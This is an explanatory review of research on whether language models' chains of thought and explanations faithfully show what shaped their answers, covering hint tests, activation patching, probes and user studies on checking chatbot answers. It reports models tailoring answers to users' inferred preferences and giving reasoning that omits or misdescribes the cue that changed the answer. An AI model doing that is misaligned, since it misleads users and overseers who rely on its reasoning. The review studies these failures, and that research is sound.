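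*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. Part of the network did the arithmetic, while another part worked like a lookup table for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the reply left out the lookup table.

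### Reasoning, justifications and sources

*Chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Each new word depends on the text so far, so the written steps can affect the answer, and they often make it more accurate. A justification written after the answer can't have affected it. In the skin cancer study, GPT-4V even wrote justifications for another model's diagnoses.

A cited source gives the user evidence about the claim rather than about the model. The user can check the claim against the source, so the source can be useful even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

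Users may not see the model's original reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic products appear to show a summary of it instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). A summary can leave out an influence mentioned in the full reasoning.

Researchers often treat chain of thought as an account of what a model computed. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the main method or a safety claim depended on the reasoning being faithful. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI (40%).

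### The hint test

To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is B". If the answer changes from C to B, the hint probably caused the change. If the model justifies B on other grounds and never mentions the hint, its reasoning has left out the probable cause of its answer.

A single pair of answers is weak evidence, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations also vary between runs. The test therefore needs many questions.

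Turpin and colleagues made the test well known in 2023. In one version, they reordered the answer options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions where B was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

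In 2025, Chen and others used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which are models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so longer reasoning is not necessarily more complete.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. These rates are mostly higher than those from 2025, but part of the difference could come from how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases,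 the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Young also searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who reads only the answer will therefore usually not learn about the hint. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but answers are much shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of it anyway. A keyword can also appear in reasoning that doesn't treat the hint as an influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same questions and models, found this mismatch between reasoning and answer in 19.6% of cases for one model and 94.7% for another.

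Outside a test, the influence is often less obvious than "I think the answer is B". A chatbot with access to a user's emails may adapt its answer to political views expressed in them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied this with 15 open-weight models, including several of the largest. They asked the models about matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. They put the user's preference either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as one that fetches emails. They either stated it outright or left the model to infer it from raw messages, notes or browsing history.

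They then took the answers that followed the preference and measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, it did so less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Another language model scored the reasoning. A second scoring model gave higher rates for every model but reproduced the main findings.

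### What a missing hint shows

An explanation can be accurate but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly classes incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They took cases in which a hint had changed a small model's answer but the reasoning hadn't mentioned the hint, then replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had helped to produce those answers. Further tests indicated that the hint changed answers partly by changing the reasoning.

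Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question. For one model and one kind of hint, the chance that at least one response in 16 mentioned the hint was close to 90%. But a user normally reads only one response, and the chance that a single response mentions the hint could be much lower. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one in 16 would do so 89% of the time. For two other kinds of hint, extra responses made little difference.

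Their distinction matters less to someone looking for false cues. Suppose a doctor gives a chatbot a patient's notes and a referral letter that suggests pneumonia. The chatbot reasons sensibly about the cough and fever, but it would have given a different diagnosis without the letter. Its reasoning may be partly faithful, but the doctor doesn't learn from it that the diagnosis depended on the letter.

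*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows that reasoning can affect a model's answer even when the model later misdescribes that effect. The researchers inserted text into models' reasoning, which reliably changed the answers. When asked to explain those answers, most models rarely mentioned the inserted text. Qwen3-235B was a partial exception, disclosing the text about 71% of the time when it was plausible but only 17.9% when it was extreme.

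Written reasoning can also stay much the same when the answer changes. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. When a model's answers were opposite, its two pieces of reasoning were still 96% as similar as when its answers matched, so the reasoning is very unlikely to have shown why the answer changed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer.

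### Replacing activations inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers that parts of the network compute for a particular input, and see what happens to the answer. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used this method to find out how hints change answers to multiple-choice questions. They concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one place in the text to another. The procedure has four steps:

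1. Run the model on a question without a hint. Suppose it correctly answers C. Record each head's output at the point where the answer begins.
2. Add "I think the answer is B" and run it again. The answer changes to B.
3. Run the question with the hint once more, but replace one head's output with the recording from step 1. Let the rest of the network work as usual.
4. Check whether the answer has gone back to C.

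Gupta and colleagues ranked the heads by how many changed answers each one reversed by itself. They then replaced the top eight together on answers they had set aside for testing, which restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of cases in three models. Replacing eight random heads restored at most 8%, so the result wasn't just due to disturbing the network. The same few heads accounted for most of the effect of four kinds of hint, including a false earlier answer attributed to the model and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.

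In a fourth model, the effect was spread over more heads. The heads also played only a modest role when models answered in their own words, which is how most people use models, instead of choosing an option.

The experiment shows that the output of those heads helps turn the hint into a wrong answer. This is a cause within the model, and the experiment provides no evidence about causes in the world. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a comparison prompt without the hint, so it suits developers and researchers rather than people using a chatbot.

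Reading activations is easier than replacing them. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin with probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint, about as accurately as a language model that read the full reasoning. As with the tissue images that revealed their medical centre, this doesn't prove that the model relies on the information the probes detect, but it could help developers choose which answers to investigate.

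### Predicting a model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because stronger models are harder to mislead. They propose instead to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. For example, if a model gives a patient's age as its reason for ruling out heart disease, the observer should expect a different answer for a much older patient.

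Their measure is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, with five language models as observers. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the models tested.

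The team tested whether an observer would learn just as much from any sensible argument for the same answer. They replaced the model's explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The replacements helped the observer less than the model's own explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about the model itself.

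Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again hit the four men but violated the principle it had cited.

The men died in both versions, so the stated principle can't have been what decided the answer.

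In its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of whether reasoning was faithful. It described the written reasoning of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". That statement is about whether the model does what its reasoning describes, and reasoning could pass that test while still omitting a hint that had shaped it.

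### Spotting wrong answers

An explanation that helps predict a model's next answer may not show whether its current answer is right. A model that always followed the referral letter, and always mentioned it, would be easy to predict but would repeat every mistake in the letter.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, people who saw the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. An explanation could sound equally assured whether the model's internal probability for its answer was 55% or 95%.

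Palod and colleagues tested which kinds of explanation help people notice errors. Five groups of 25 people who had finished high school judged answers to eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Few could have solved the problems alone. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The rates given below for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's other figures.

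| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Justification written afterwards | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and justifications persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports this only in part. The full reasoning led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments did, and it raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of six points could easily be chance. The two-sided arguments still look promising for people who most want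 to avoid accepting a wrong answer.

### Explanations compared with evidence

For many everyday questions, users can look at the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants either used the verdict or chose to do more research. Everyone saw the model's certainty as a percentage and could open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page.

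| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the model's uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts. They did make people less likely to open all the documents, apparently because the explanations served as summaries. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. Some compared the explanations with the documents and became suspicious when they didn't match.

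Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let people evaluate the verdicts. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group without the documents, so it can't show how much they helped. It does show that people will read evidence when it is short and close at hand. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

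In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied experienced quiz players in two tournaments. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen system was right 59.4% of the time. People and models did better together, with 81.7% of final answers right.

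Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. The players had just heard those clues, so they could check whether the proposed answer fitted them. But the researchers didn't assign explanations at random. A system that cited clues may also have given better answers, or may have cited them mainly on easier questions, so the explanations may not account for the whole 12% increase.

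The players judged explanations imperfectly. A language model rated the explanations, and its ratings of how well they showed an understanding of the question and how coherent their reasoning was best predicted whether a system was right. The players' choices depended more on superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Only the use of evidence was among the six best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices.

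However, the teams improved with practice. When the two systems disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% of the time later. During the games, they could see how often each system was right, feedback that most experiments on explanations don't provide.

### Stated confidence, repeated answers and sources

A chatbot can also state how confident it is. Palod and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues, who found that language models often state too much confidence, especially on specialised subjects. In the quiz tournaments, confidence scores mattered most when a team and a system disagreed, but choosing the answer by the system's confidence then did little better than chance. One reason is that the 16 systems calculated their scores differently, so 93% from one could mean less than 87% from another.

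Agreement between answers was more informative. Teams switched to a correct answer 82% of the time when both systems gave it, but only 45% of the time when the systems disagreed. Agreement can also mislead teams. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

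A user with only one chatbot can ask the same question several times. If the answers differ, at least some of them are wrong, which a single confident explanation would have hidden. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answers aren't independent. A model that has learned a wrong date may give it every time. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found the same problem with longer reasoning, which often repeated the wrong answer the model had given without reasoning. Repeating a question also can't reveal the effect of a hint that is in the prompt every time.

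Sources have the advantage of not coming from the model, if they exist and support the claim. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues summarise, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues add that people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The links may therefore have helped partly by looking credible. The researchers had chosen accurate sources, but less accurate ones might look just as credible.

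People don't reliably trust an answer more when it is better supported. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), naming sources raised trust more than anything else the study tested, but only for factual or technical questions, and trust did not always match the quality of the answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched each claim in an answer with evidence from research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the display, but their reliance on the model didn't change significantly. Several made few edits to the model's text because they were short of time.

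For a factual question, the best of these checks is for the user to read a source. When there is no source, an easy check is to ask the question several times, since disagreement between the answers is a warning. A written explanation is most useful when it points to something the user can check, such as a clue in the question or a sentence in a document.

### Checking answers outside the laboratory

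In most experiments, people accept or reject one recommendation. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can instead rephrase the question, ask for reasons, generate a new answer or look up a fact elsewhere. But they may not use these options. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and performed worse.

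Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how users respond to a chatbot's answers in real conversations. They collected 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, and used a language model to classify the messages. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these pairs and moved on in the rest. Questioning and disputing were concentrated in certain conversations, and among those with at least five such pairs, the most sceptical tenth had a rate above 70%.

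Answers that sounded well sourced often gave users no source to open. Wording that appealed to research, experts or another authority appeared in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address appeared in only 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The software that searched for such wording made mistakes, and Biswas and Lin estimate that the true ratio is nearer 16 to 1. The records may also have lost some links that users saw. In the records from Perplexity, a search service, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no source attached.

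Answers that expressed uncertainty were slightly more likely to prompt a request for evidence or confirmation. In conversations that began with a search for information, users who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to dispute the answer than to ask for support for it. These are associations, and the records don't show whether users were right to object. They also don't show whether users followed a link or searched elsewhere, so someone who moved on may still have checked the answer.

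When users did check within the conversation, they were asking the model that had made the claim, so a question like "Are you sure?" could only produce more text from that model. Proposing a correction may be worse, because "I think it's Monday" has the same form as the hints that changed correct answers in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. If the chatbot then agrees, the user can't tell whether it has found an error or followed the suggestion. Users can avoid that problem by asking again in a new conversation without proposing an answer, or they can open the original document and not rely on the model at all.
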